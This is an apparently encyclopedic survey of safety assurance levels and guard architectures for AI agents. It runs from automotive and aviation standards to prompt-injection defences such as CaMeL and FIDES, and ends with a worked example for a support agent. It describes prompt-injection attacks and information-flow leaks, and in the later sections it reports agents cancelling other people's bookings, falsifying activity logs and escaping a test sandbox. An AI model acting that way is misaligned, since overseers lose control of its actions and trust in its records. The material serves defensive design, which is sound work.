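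The Clementine spacecraft was lost when a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Rushby concludes that the partition that controls such a device must check the commands it receives as well as isolate its clients from each other.

Isolated programs can still disturb each other through the machine they control. The autothrottle manages thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, but changing either affects both speed and flight path. In older airliners, the two functions ran on separate computers with no higher-level system to coordinate them, and they constantly upset each other's control without any memory or timing violation. Rushby counts this among the disadvantages of the old architecture and argues that such functions need closer coordination.

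### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262 calls the goal of isolation freedom from interference, which means that no failure spreads from one component to another in a way that could breach a safety requirement. In *A question about ISO26262*, an email to a specialist mailing list, Haworth (2017) doubted that the formal definition was exactly what its drafters had intended. The definition refers to one component's failure causing another to fail, and the standard defines failure as losing the ability to perform a function. Read narrowly, the definition would not cover a program that corrupts another program's memory while still performing its own function.

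In practice, engineers treat such corruption as interference. The standard sorts the relevant software faults into three groups, for which ZVEI lists countermeasures:

| Group | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | A QM program runs too long and blocks a braking function | A watchdog, which resets or shuts down the controller if the function does not report on time |
| Memory | A QM program writes to an address that holds the brake pressure | A memory protection unit, which blocks the write |
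| Exchange of information | A speed message arrives altered, late or twice | A checksum and a sequence number, which the receiver verifies |

Some countermeasures prevent interference, while others detect it and limit the damage. For example, a program can store each important value twice, once with every bit inverted, and compare the copies when it reads them. A mismatch reveals an accidental overwrite but does not undo it. ZVEI accepts detection only if the system can still reach or keep a safe state afterwards. For ASIL C and D, developers typically need the memory protection unit.

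Simple countermeasures can fail unexpectedly. Rushby reports that a program on the Magellan spacecraft got stuck in a loop that only reset the watchdog, so the watchdog never intervened. ZVEI's strongest measure against timing faults, which developers typically need only for ASIL C and D, would address this case. It records when a program passes certain points and checks that the program reaches them in the right order.

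ZVEI's worked example, a steering column lock, shows that message checks can't catch every fault. The lock must never engage while the car is moving, and its software gets the car's speed from another controller. Engineers add a rule that the software may treat the speed as zero only if the message passes its checksum and sequence checks. They also require the speed signal to arrive with ASIL D integrity. Without that requirement, a faulty speed program could calculate zero by mistake and send it with a valid checksum.

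### Independence and dependent failure analysis

Components of different levels can share a controller if they are free from interference, but decomposition, which lowers the levels of redundant components, requires independence. The functional safety consultancy exida distinguishes the two by the failures they rule out. Freedom from interference rules out only harmful cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another to fail. Independence also rules out harmful common cause failures, in which a single event makes both components fail, even if neither affects the other. Two brake programs written from the same faulty specification may therefore be free from interference but not independent.

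Engineers look for such links through dependent failure analysis. For each set of components that are supposed to fail separately, they check whether a failure in one could spread to another and whether one event could cause several to fail at once. If a link could lead to a breach of a safety goal, they remove its cause or add a measure that controls its effects. Other links may remain. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* describes the work as resource-intensive because engineers must examine every part of the design.

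E-Gas is the car industry's three-layer monitoring concept for engine control. A working group of German car makers developed it for vehicles in which software, instead of a cable, connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. Texas Instruments, which makes chips for such controllers, calls it a well-trusted architecture that may suit other applications if it fits their constraints.

The function layer runs the engine. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque the driver wants and opens the throttle accordingly.

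The function monitor is a separate program, usually on the same processor. It calculates the maximum torque permissible for the pedal position and compares it with an estimate of the engine's actual torque. If the estimate stays above the maximum for too long, the monitor limits the throttle or cuts the fuel. It would do so, for example, if a programming error left the throttle open after the driver released the pedal. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's commentary on the concept, includes the principle that monitoring should depend as little as possible on the driver's reaction.

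The third layer checks the processor, because a damaged arithmetic unit could cause errors in both the engine program and its monitor. A separate chip sends the processor test questions, and the processor must return the right answers within a set time. If it fails repeatedly, the chip can disable the throttle's power supply by itself, and a spring returns the throttle to a nearly closed position. The chip can check the answers without any information about the engine, and dSPACE, which sells a development computer based on the concept, notes that this layer depends less on the application than the others.

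In the electric motor example, Favaro and Piovesan refused to lower any level while the safety check shared a processor and memory with the main program. E-Gas allows the sharing, but its designers must then protect the monitor's memory and running time from the engine program and rely on the separate chip to catch processor faults. The following checklist covers causes that could still defeat the engine program and its monitor together:

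| Shared cause | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts both calculations | A voltage monitor outside the processor that disables the throttle |
| Clock | A slow clock delays both programs and the timers that should notice | A separate clock in the monitoring chip |
| Library | Both call the same faulty routine to look up torque values | Separate routines, or one routine built to the higher level |
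| Requirement | Both use a specification that permits too much torque at low speed | A limit derived afresh from the hazard and reviewed separately |
| Team | One engineer misreads the pedal sensor's data sheet and writes both programs | Different engineers who work from the original data sheet |
| Tool | A compiler mistranslates the same operation in both programs | A different compiler, or tests on the final machine code |

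Engineers can test the power and clock rows by lowering the voltage or slowing the clock on a test bench. Errors caused by shared requirements or shared misunderstandings are harder to find, because both programs produce the same wrong output and pass the tests their developers thought to write. Separating the programs' memory does not protect against these errors. Having separate teams write the programs may help, though experiments on independently written software have cast doubt on how much.

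### Interference in multicore processors

Isolating even conventional software can be difficult on a multicore processor, which runs several programs at once on separate cores. The cores usually share memory, a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) and the connections between them, so programs can slow each other down even when they exchange no data.

Suppose a control program has a 10-millisecond window and needs 8 milliseconds when it runs alone, 4 of which it spends waiting for memory. If traffic from the other cores doubles the waiting time, the program needs 12 milliseconds and misses its deadline. Temporal partitioning has then failed, even though no program has accessed another's memory or overrun its own window.

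DO-178C, published in 2011, does not address this problem. According to Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft, EASA based its 2022 guidance on recommendations that certification authorities made in a 2016 position paper. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is substantially the same as the EASA document. The guidance applies to processors with at least two active cores if any of the software or the hardware is at level A, B or C.

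EASA asks developers to identify every "interference channel", meaning any property of the processor or its platform software through which programs could interfere with one another. They must then mitigate the channels that matter and verify that the mitigation works. At levels A and B, they must also show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the processor can supply. Developers may skip identifying channels if all the software and hardware is at level C or below and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, but then they are not allowed to test programs separately.

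If developers have demonstrated robust partitioning in both memory and time, they can verify each program and measure its longest running time in isolation. Otherwise, they must run all the other software in its final configuration when they test any program whose interference they have not mitigated. A change to one program may then force them to repeat tests on others.

Developers can rarely be certain that they have found every channel, because manufacturers keep much of a processor's internal design confidential. EASA warns that simulations of those internals are less likely to reveal errors than tests on the real processor, and it explains how to handle a channel discovered late in a project. The guidance also assumes that each program stays on the core assigned to it at start-up. Operating systems on ordinary servers routinely move programs between cores. Developers who want to do this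 in an aircraft must justify it separately, for example by switching only among configurations they have already qualified.

At levels A and B, developers must also include ways to detect failures inside the processor and contain their effects within the equipment. EASA suggests a "safety net" outside the processor, designed on the assumption that part of the system will misbehave. The separate chip in E-Gas works on the same principle, since it can close the throttle regardless of why the processor gave a wrong answer.

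## The view that only conventional software outside the model should carry high levels

Those who would reserve high assurance levels for conventional software treat an agent's language model as something that may go wrong in any way, much as E-Gas treats the engine program. Bloomfield and Rushby reach this position from critical engineering practice, a tradition they call the dependability perspective.

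### Why the model gets little credit

Bloomfield and Rushby think that verifying a critical component largely requires knowing how it works in every circumstance, and that engineers can rarely know this about a learned component. A reviewer can read the support agent's ownership check line by line and work out its result for any database and any sender. Nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

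Under this view, a system can still include weakly understood components if a highly assured guard protects against their failures, and the guard can be much simpler than what it guards. Protection systems in a nuclear plant, for example, monitor pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow, and act when a reading leaves the range that engineers know to be safe. Their designers need to understand the limits of that range, which is far easier than understanding everything the reactor might do within them.

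AI developers have mostly tried to improve the model instead. Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national safety frameworks in 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming (attacking the model to find its faults), and mitigation by adjusting the model, such as by fine-tuning. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. The restraint comes from the same weights as the dangerous behaviour and depends on the same reading of the context. If hidden text in a ticket leads the support agent's model to treat a deletion as authorised, training the model to refuse unauthorised deletions will not help, because the mistake about authorisation comes before the decision to refuse.

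### Ways to arrange a guard

On this view, a guard can carry the assurance level a hazard requires only if its developers have built and checked it to that level. A guard that is itself poorly understood, such as a second language model that reviews the first one's actions, may catch most mistakes and be well worth using, but it cannot carry that level.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, compare the possible arrangements for aircraft that contain neural networks. With no guard, the network must meet the whole safety requirement itself. Engineers have no broadly accepted way to establish a network's failure rate or the assurance it has achieved, so Fenn and colleagues think this arrangement might suit functions with minimal safety requirements but is unlikely to be acceptable for more demanding ones. By this reasoning, a support agent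 that only suggests labels for tickets could run without a guard.

Adding an assured monitor and an assured backup changes the allocation of levels. The monitor checks the complex function and switches to the backup, which is simpler and conventional, when it detects danger. For ordinary software, current practice would allow level C for the complex function, with level A for the monitor and backup. In the support agent, the backup could be a short program that stops work on the ticket and queues it for a human engineer.

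It is difficult to choose what the monitor should check. A monitor that checks the network's inputs needs a description of the inputs the network handles badly. One that checks only outputs needs a definition of a safe output that holds for any input. A third design gives the monitor its own sensors, but these will usually be poorer than the main system's. For that reason, Rushby and two co-authors proposed in 2020 that the monitor should use the main system's sensors to build a model of the surroundings.

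A guard that relies on the main system's information about the world can work perfectly and still fail. If a car's perception software misses a pedestrian, a flawless collision calculation will approve a path that hits her. A gateway that checks a refund against the invoice total has the same weakness if the language model extracted that total from the invoice. The gateway's arithmetic could deserve a high level, but the total would be only as dependable as the model.

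Designers can also layer several guards so that fewer wrong requests reach the assured one at the back. Suppose the support agent requests a wrong deletion on one ticket in 1,000, and the gateway lets through one in 10,000 of those requests. The company then loses a database about once in 10 million tickets. Adding a second model that stops nine in ten wrong requests before they reach the gateway would reduce this to once in 100 million, if the model's misses are independent of the gateway's. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past the second model can use it every time, which removes the tenfold improvement. A cautious designer therefore uses the outer layer to reduce interruptions and claims no assurance for it.

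*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes another possible outer layer, which translates an agent's inputs and outputs into events in a formal model and continuously estimates the probability of failure. Operators could use this estimate to notice when an agent begins to behave unusually, but it is much weaker evidence about an input that an attacker has designed to be unlike anything seen before.

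### Simplex and runtime assurance

The idea of protecting a complex controller with a simple one is older than modern AI. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without trusting the new version. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module checks whether a simpler, well-understood controller could still recover from the present state. The module switches to the simpler controller before recovery becomes impossible.

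A decision module needs little information to keep a drone from crossing a boundary. If the drone flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres, so the module must take control at least 60 metres from the boundary. At half the speed, 17.5 metres would be enough. The calculation requires the drone's position, speed and worst-case braking, and is the same whether a bug, a neural network or an attacker is steering.

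The standards body ASTM International adopted this pattern, usually called runtime assurance, for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. Fenn and colleagues cite the 2021 edition and find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation. They are less sure that it works around learned components. If the protective wrapper must reach level A, current aviation processes impose three conditions:

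- The learned function itself must reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that partitioning and similar methods could in principle satisfy the last condition, but they doubt whether anyone can satisfy the other two.

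Aviation's requirement for level C conflicts with the view that the model should get no credit. A company that followed aviation's rules would have to find level C evidence for a language model or keep the model out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Favaro and Piovesan's motor controller, with its QM(D) processor, is a closer precedent for this view than aviation is.

Detecting every failure is hard for a vision system, because monitors for unfamiliar images are often neural networks themselves, but it is easier for some of an agent's actions. If the failure is "deletes a database that the sender does not own", a gateway can detect every case by looking up two records. However, Fenn and colleagues warn against feeding a monitor inputs that the complex function has already processed, because the processing code would then need the same assurance level as the monitor. The gateway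 should therefore take the sender's identity from the company's login system and ignore any name that the model writes in its request.

Simplex also depends on knowing when recovery is still possible. No equivalent of a braking equation can calculate this for a support agent, but the company can make more actions recoverable. If the database service keeps every deleted database for 30 days, a wrong deletion causes an outage that an engineer can repair.

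### CaMeL

Security researchers have built the same separation into agents to deal with prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which extends the dual-LLM pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans without reading untrusted text, while another reads the text without access to tools.

Suppose a support engineer asks the agent to summarise a customer's latest ticket and email the summary to the account manager. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

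1. The planning model reads the engineer's request, but not the ticket, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the ticket, obtains a summary, looks up the account manager's address and sends the email.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the ticket to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
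4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value that shows where the value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the records and allows or refuses the call.

Hidden text in the ticket cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the ticket. The hidden text can still corrupt the summary, but the email tool's policy can require the address to come from the company's own records, so the corrupted summary would at least go to the right person.

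Researchers commonly test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure there than three common defences (removing tools that the task does not need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it), with a comparatively modest reduction in completed tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's completion rate at 67%. The other 33% overstates the share of tasks lost to CaMeL's protections, since unprotected agents fail some tasks too.

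CaMeL can also leak information through the behaviour of its programs. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number, which anyone who can read the page's access log could count. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, which puts designs like CaMeL on a formal footing, identifies a subtler leak through branches that a program does not take. The following program illustrates the problem:

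```
copy = True
flag = True
if secret:
    flag = False
if flag:
    copy = False
```

At the end, `copy` always equals `secret`. Suppose the interpreter marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If `secret` is true, the program changes `flag`, which the interpreter marks, and then skips the second branch, so `copy` stays unmarked. If `secret` is false, `flag` stays unmarked, so the interpreter doesn't mark `copy` when the second branch changes it. Because `copy` is unmarked in both cases, the program can send it anywhere.

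A one-bit leak is ordinary in this field, as Garby acknowledges, and an attacker who controls only the data cannot write these lines. But the planning model could write something similar by accident. The example also shows why the interpreter needs its own evidence before anyone assigns it a high level. Tallam and Miller objected in 2025 that CaMeL's safeguards rested on benchmark results. They recommended machine-checked proofs and a simpler language than Python, whose dynamic types and exceptions make programs hard to analyse before they run.

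### FIDES

CaMeL's planner produces a fixed program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which instead keeps the ordinary agent loop and controls what information reaches the planning model as the loop runs.

Every piece of data carries two labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and only people on both lists may read data that combines two pieces. If Ana and Ben may read a ticket, and Ben and Carl may read a log, only Ben may read a summary of both.

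In a simple agent, one untrusted ticket would make the whole context untrusted, along with every later action. FIDES avoids this by storing the ticket's text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool, and the scaffold fills in the text when it makes the call. If the task requires reading the text, the planning model can send it to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable.

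Before a tool call, conventional code checks the labels against a policy. Consequential actions must come from a trusted context, and each piece of data may go only to people on its list of readers. For an email, the policy might require the decision to send and the address to be trusted but allow an untrusted message.

When the next step depends on what the ticket says, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the customer wants a restart, and read the answer directly. A yes-or-no answer limits the untrusted text's influence to one bit, and a choice among four actions limits it to two. This leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but it doesn't limit the harm. If the question is whether to delete a database, one wrong answer can destroy it, so the ownership check in the gateway is still necessary.

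FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Its definition treats the sequence of tool calls that the agent actually made as a function *g* from the initial data to the final data. If two sets of initial data *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ only in their secrets, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must agree on everything public. The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

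### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with 36 attacks planted in the data, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An unprotected planner allowed 152 attempts to succeed. The best earlier defence they tested, which asks the model to discard unneeded tools at the start, allowed 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on.

The checks also stopped every attack on the simple planner. Security therefore came from the conventional code, and FIDES's hidden variables served to win back tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. The completion rates without attacks show how many it won back:

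| Planner | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Simple, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the simple planner under the same checks. A company that now runs an unprotected agent would care more about the fall from 84% to 50%.

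Some of that loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the integrity of the context. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss from using CaMeL will keep shrinking as models get better at planning and writing code.

The policies block some tasks on purpose, so better models will not recover all of them. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants an agent to do. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the email and calendar tasks. Yes-or-no questions might make some of these tasks possible, but Costa and colleagues left that mechanism out of the experiment.

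The perfect security score also needs qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to choose its labels before it knows which types attackers will use. They also excluded attacks that only altered text without changing the agent's actions, so a false summary would count as harmless even if it led an engineer to restart the wrong server.

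CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trustworthy. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker could trick an employee into pasting in a malicious request. The assumption is also weaker when agents work together, because one agent's output may become another's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines this case, using an instruction planted in a database that passes between agents. The support agent's requests are untrusted from the start, because strangers write its tickets. The company would have to treat its own standing instructions as the request and every ticket as untrusted data.

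### Harms that depend on meaning

A conventional guard can compare an address with a list or an amount with a limit, but it cannot tell whether an email is misleading. If the support agent tells a customer that last night's backup succeeded when it failed, a guard that checks the recipient and format will let the email through, and the customer may delete the only good copy of the data.

Information-flow controls do not detect bad judgement either. In one banking task, Costa and colleagues asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, assumed it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. FIDES correctly followed its rules in allowing this, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

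A guard can also enforce the wrong rule. For example, "Delete only if the sender owns the database" could let a former employee delete a database from an account that nobody closed. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this kind of problem with "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system against a formal specification and a model of the world. They count eight steps in engineering critical systems and find only three in these proposals. The missing steps include analyzing hazards and validating safety requirements, which they consider among the hardest and most prone to failure.

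Proponents of conventional guards have three main answers. The first is to narrow the task until little depends on what a message means. The company could replace free-form email with a template that states which server the agent restarted and when, and the gateway could check both facts against the server's records. The agent could not then explain anything unusual, and the company may have wanted a language model for that purpose.

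Another answer is to require outputs that code can check. The system could require the agent to cite a log entry for every claim that a backup succeeded, and the gateway could confirm that the entry exists and records a success. This works for claims that a record can directly confirm. For a diagnosis such as "your shop is slow because of the new payment plug-in", the code can confirm that the cited entry exists but not that it supports the conclusion.

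The remaining answer is to accept crude guards that rarely intervene. A rule could hold every email that mentions data loss until an engineer has read it. If the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and the rule holds 1% of them, the engineers have 100 to read and can read them properly. If it holds 20%, they have 2,000 and will probably start approving them unread. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the stakes. Read-only actions on public data would proceed after a basic check, changes within the user's own environment would need a light confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible or externally visible actions would need full checks and strong approval.

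Crude intervention works best where stopping is safe. Fenn and colleagues note that using a monitor that only disconnects a faulty function rests on the assumption that losing the function matters less than letting it misbehave. That assumption does not hold for the agent that restarts failed hospital servers, so its guard would need a backup that can do the job, such as a fixed restart procedure or an engineer on call. The hospital would also have to be able to tolerate relying on that backup as often as the guard invoked it.

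## A worked assignment for a scaffold, its tools and its monitors

As of December 2026, no standard prescribes assurance levels for the parts of an AI agent. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods, including the use of conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI controls. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is still in preparation and has a similar scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. Comments on ISO/IEC's draft of the third part, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms for agents faster than they are developing the theory needed to combine and certify them.

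The following assignment for the support agent is therefore only an illustration, and another engineer could justify different letters. It uses the car industry's procedure, including QM and decomposition.

### Hazards and ratings

Five hazards cover most of the serious harm that the support agent could do:

| Hazard | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Exposure | Chance of stopping it | Sum | Level |
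|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a database without its owner's request | S3 | No | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| A key to the company's systems leaves in an email | S3 | No | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| One customer's private data reaches another customer | S2 | No | E4 | C3 | 9 | C |
| Repeated restarts keep many customers offline for hours | S3, lowered to S2 | Yes | E4 | C2 | 8 | B |
| The agent reports a failed backup as good, and the customer deletes the only other copy | S3 | No | E2 | C2 | 7 | A |

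The severity classes are annoyance (S1), a serious loss for one customer (S2), and a loss that could close a business or affect many customers at once (S3). The car standard doesn't rate reversibility, but this assignment lowers severity by one class if staff can restore the earlier state with the company's own tools.

Exposure needs the most care. An attacker can open a ticket at any time, so any hazard that an outsider can bring about gets E4. The false backup report gets E2 because it does harm only if a backup has failed and a customer is about to rely on it, which an outsider can't easily arrange. The last rating depends on whether somebody would step in. A deletion gets C3 because it takes seconds, and a leaked key gets C2 because staff who notice the leak may be able to revoke the key before anyone uses it.

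The company assigns these ratings as if the guard and the approval screen were absent. If it lowered a rating because of them and then also counted them as barriers, it would credit the same protection twice.

Changes to the service itself can lower a rating. If the company kept deleted databases for 30 days, the severity of a wrong deletion would fall to S2 and the level to C. If it also gave owners a day's notice before each deletion, most would object in time (C1), and the level would fall to A. However, the company would need strong evidence that the agent could not empty the store of deleted databases or suppress the notice. The rest of the example assumes that the company has made neither change.

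Engineers should test whether an action is reversible instead of assuming that it is. Lu and Bengio's *AI Safety* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo this, but it couldn't. No attacker was involved, and the missing safeguard was an ownership check.

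### Levels for the parts

| Part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | QM | Conventional parts must prevent each hazard whatever the model produces |
| Context builder | C for the code that labels each text with its source and permitted readers, QM for the rest | The gateway relies on these labels to stop leaks |
| Tool gateway | C | It enforces the rules against leaks and limits the number of restarts |
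| Credential store | D | Anyone who obtains the deletion key can bypass the deletion guard |
| Sandbox | C | It keeps log-searching programs away from outside addresses |
| Conventional guard | D | It is the barrier against a wrong deletion |
| Model-based monitor | QM | Nobody can specify what it will miss |
| Log | B | Staff can revoke a leaked key or stop an outage only if they learn of it |
| Shutdown control | B | Staff need it to end a series of restarts |
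| Approval screen | QM, or B(D) if approval counts towards the deletion requirement | An engineer may approve a wrong deletion if the screen misdescribes it |

The guard is separate from the gateway for the same reason that Favaro and Piovesan moved their motor check to a small chip. The gateway handles every tool and changes whenever the company adds one, so building all of it to D would be expensive. The guard only deletes databases, and only if four conditions hold:

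- The person who confirmed the deletion currently owns the database.
- That person confirmed it on the company's account page after logging in.
- The confirmation is less than an hour old.
- The request and the confirmation contain the same permanent database identifier.

The guard reads nothing from the ticket, so hidden text there cannot make it treat a deletion as authorised by the customer. But it relies on the login system, the account page and the ownership records, so they need D as well. ZVEI's steering lock depended on its speed signal in the same way. Few companies have built their login pages with anything like that rigour, and doing so may be the most expensive part of the assignment.

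The monitor can still be useful at QM. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that models acting as judges make violations less likely but cannot guarantee that none will occur. *AgentTrust* (2026) cautions against relying on Llama Guard, a family of models that classify text as safe or unsafe, because its verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text and does not take into account that the command is irreversible.

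The log's B is the most debatable grade. It could be lower because losing the log harms nobody by itself, or higher because the hazard of a leaked key would rise from C to D if staff could not learn of the leak. In either case, the gateway should write the log. In the incidents at OpenAI that Lu and Bengio describe, agents worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

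The shutdown control should also work when the scaffold has frozen, so it should disable the agent's keys instead of signalling its loop to stop. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, lists ten voluntary practices, including shutdown and monitor validation. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and they do not include grading components.

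### Splitting the deletion requirement

The worst hazard leads to the requirement that the agent system must never delete a database without its owner's confirmation. Of the splits that the car standard permits for level D, D(D) + QM(D) suits this case best. The guard carries D(D), and the model, scaffold and gateway together carry QM(D). The gateway still needs level C because of the leak hazards. The split is valid only if the guard is independent of the rest, which requires at least the following claims:

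| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The guard has the only key that can delete a database | An engineer leaves an administrator's key in a log that the agent can search |
| No other tool destroys data | The restart tool has an option that wipes the server's disk |
| The agent cannot create a confirmation | The agent can reset a customer's password and log in as that customer |
| The guard checks the same database that the service deletes | The guard checks a name, and someone renames the database before the deletion |
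| The guard decides afresh on every request | It reuses an old approval after the customer has changed their mind |
| The agent cannot change the guard's answer by overloading it | The guard times out, and the database service treats silence as consent |
| The guard's rule does not share a mistake with the agent's instructions | Both define "owner" so loosely that a former employee qualifies |
| The guard's code and its tests have different authors | One coding model writes both and misreads the same sentence twice |

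The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario close to the fifth claim. A company connects a scheduling component to its ticket-handling agent and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component, and the agent keeps using the old permissions to reach sensitive account functions.

The first two claims need to be checked again when the model is replaced, even though the model is rated only QM, because a more capable model may find routes that its predecessor missed. The OpenAI agents that Lu and Bengio discuss were in an isolated test environment with one service for downloading software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the public internet. Engineers disagree about whether an agent system can satisfy claims like these.

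The company could choose B(D) + B(D) instead, with the guard as one part and the approval screen and its engineer as the other. Each part would need less evidence, but the company would have more claims to support. The screen would have to take the database's name and owner from company records rather than the model's summary, and engineers would need time to read each request. The guard and the screen would also need different sources, because one wrong entry in a shared ownership table would cause both to fail. Billing records might serve as the second source.

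The Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, an earlier attempt to apply the car rules to AI, pairs a learned component with a rule-based check and gives each the equivalent of ASIL B. This assignment would require evidence that the learned component deserves B. The paper also contains two mistakes that designers should not copy. It splits C into A + A, which ISO does not permit, and it justifies B + B by multiplying two failure rates of 10⁻⁴, although its own table gives B a rate of 10⁻⁷. Its list of shared causes of failure is more useful, and includes common training data, similar architectures, inputs that fool both components, and situations unfamiliar to both.

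### Evidence for each part

Much of the evidence for the conventional parts can follow practice in the aviation and car industries. The learned parts need little formal evidence because the assignment gives them no credit.

| Part | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional guard | D | Tests of every combination of its conditions; proof that no path through the code skips a condition; review by people who did not write it |
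| Credential store | D | The same rigour for the code that releases keys; a complete list of keys that can delete data; attempts by a hostile team to obtain one |
| Gateway and labelling code | C | A detailed design; reviewed source code; tests that take each decision both ways; an automated check of the rules on data flows |
| Sandbox | C | A list of every file and address within reach; attempts to escape, repeated with each new model |
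| Log | B | Comparison with the tools' own records; a test that the agent stops if logging stops |
| Shutdown control | B | Timed drills on the live system, some with the scaffold frozen |
| Approval screen | QM or B(D) | For QM, ordinary usability tests; for B(D), reviewed code and trials with planted wrong deletions |
| Model and model-based monitor | QM | Records of versions; ordinary tests; measured rates of wrong requests and missed alarms, for planning only |

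The guard's four conditions have 16 combinations of true and false, so engineers can test them all and confirm that the guard deletes in one case and refuses in the other 15.

Evidence about people takes more work to gather. Suppose the company wants to show that engineers miss fewer than one wrong deletion in 100. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching 300 planted cases in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company would need about 300 planted cases without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence, and the engineers must not know which cases are planted. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easier to collect and could reveal an engineer who approves everything within two seconds.

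### Why tools cannot be graded singly

Two tools that each give an agent modest power can together let it leak data. The support agent, for example, can read logs and send email. Reading a log changes nothing, and emailing a customer is routine, but an agent that does both can send one customer's data to another. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey research on agent attacks and find that a single call may look harmless even when the whole sequence is unsafe.

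*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a calendar agent that can list events, update events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended.

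Their answer starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts as well as in broken parts. Developers using it would:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, such as the user and the other attendees.
2. Write down what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it, while attendees value prompt notice and could miss a change.
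3. Find the agent's behaviours that could cause each loss.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that code can check.

The resulting rule for privacy restricts data flows. An email may not contain event details that are private to people other than its recipient, and information derived from those details carries the same restriction, as in FIDES. The rule for prompt notice restricts the order of tool calls. An email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

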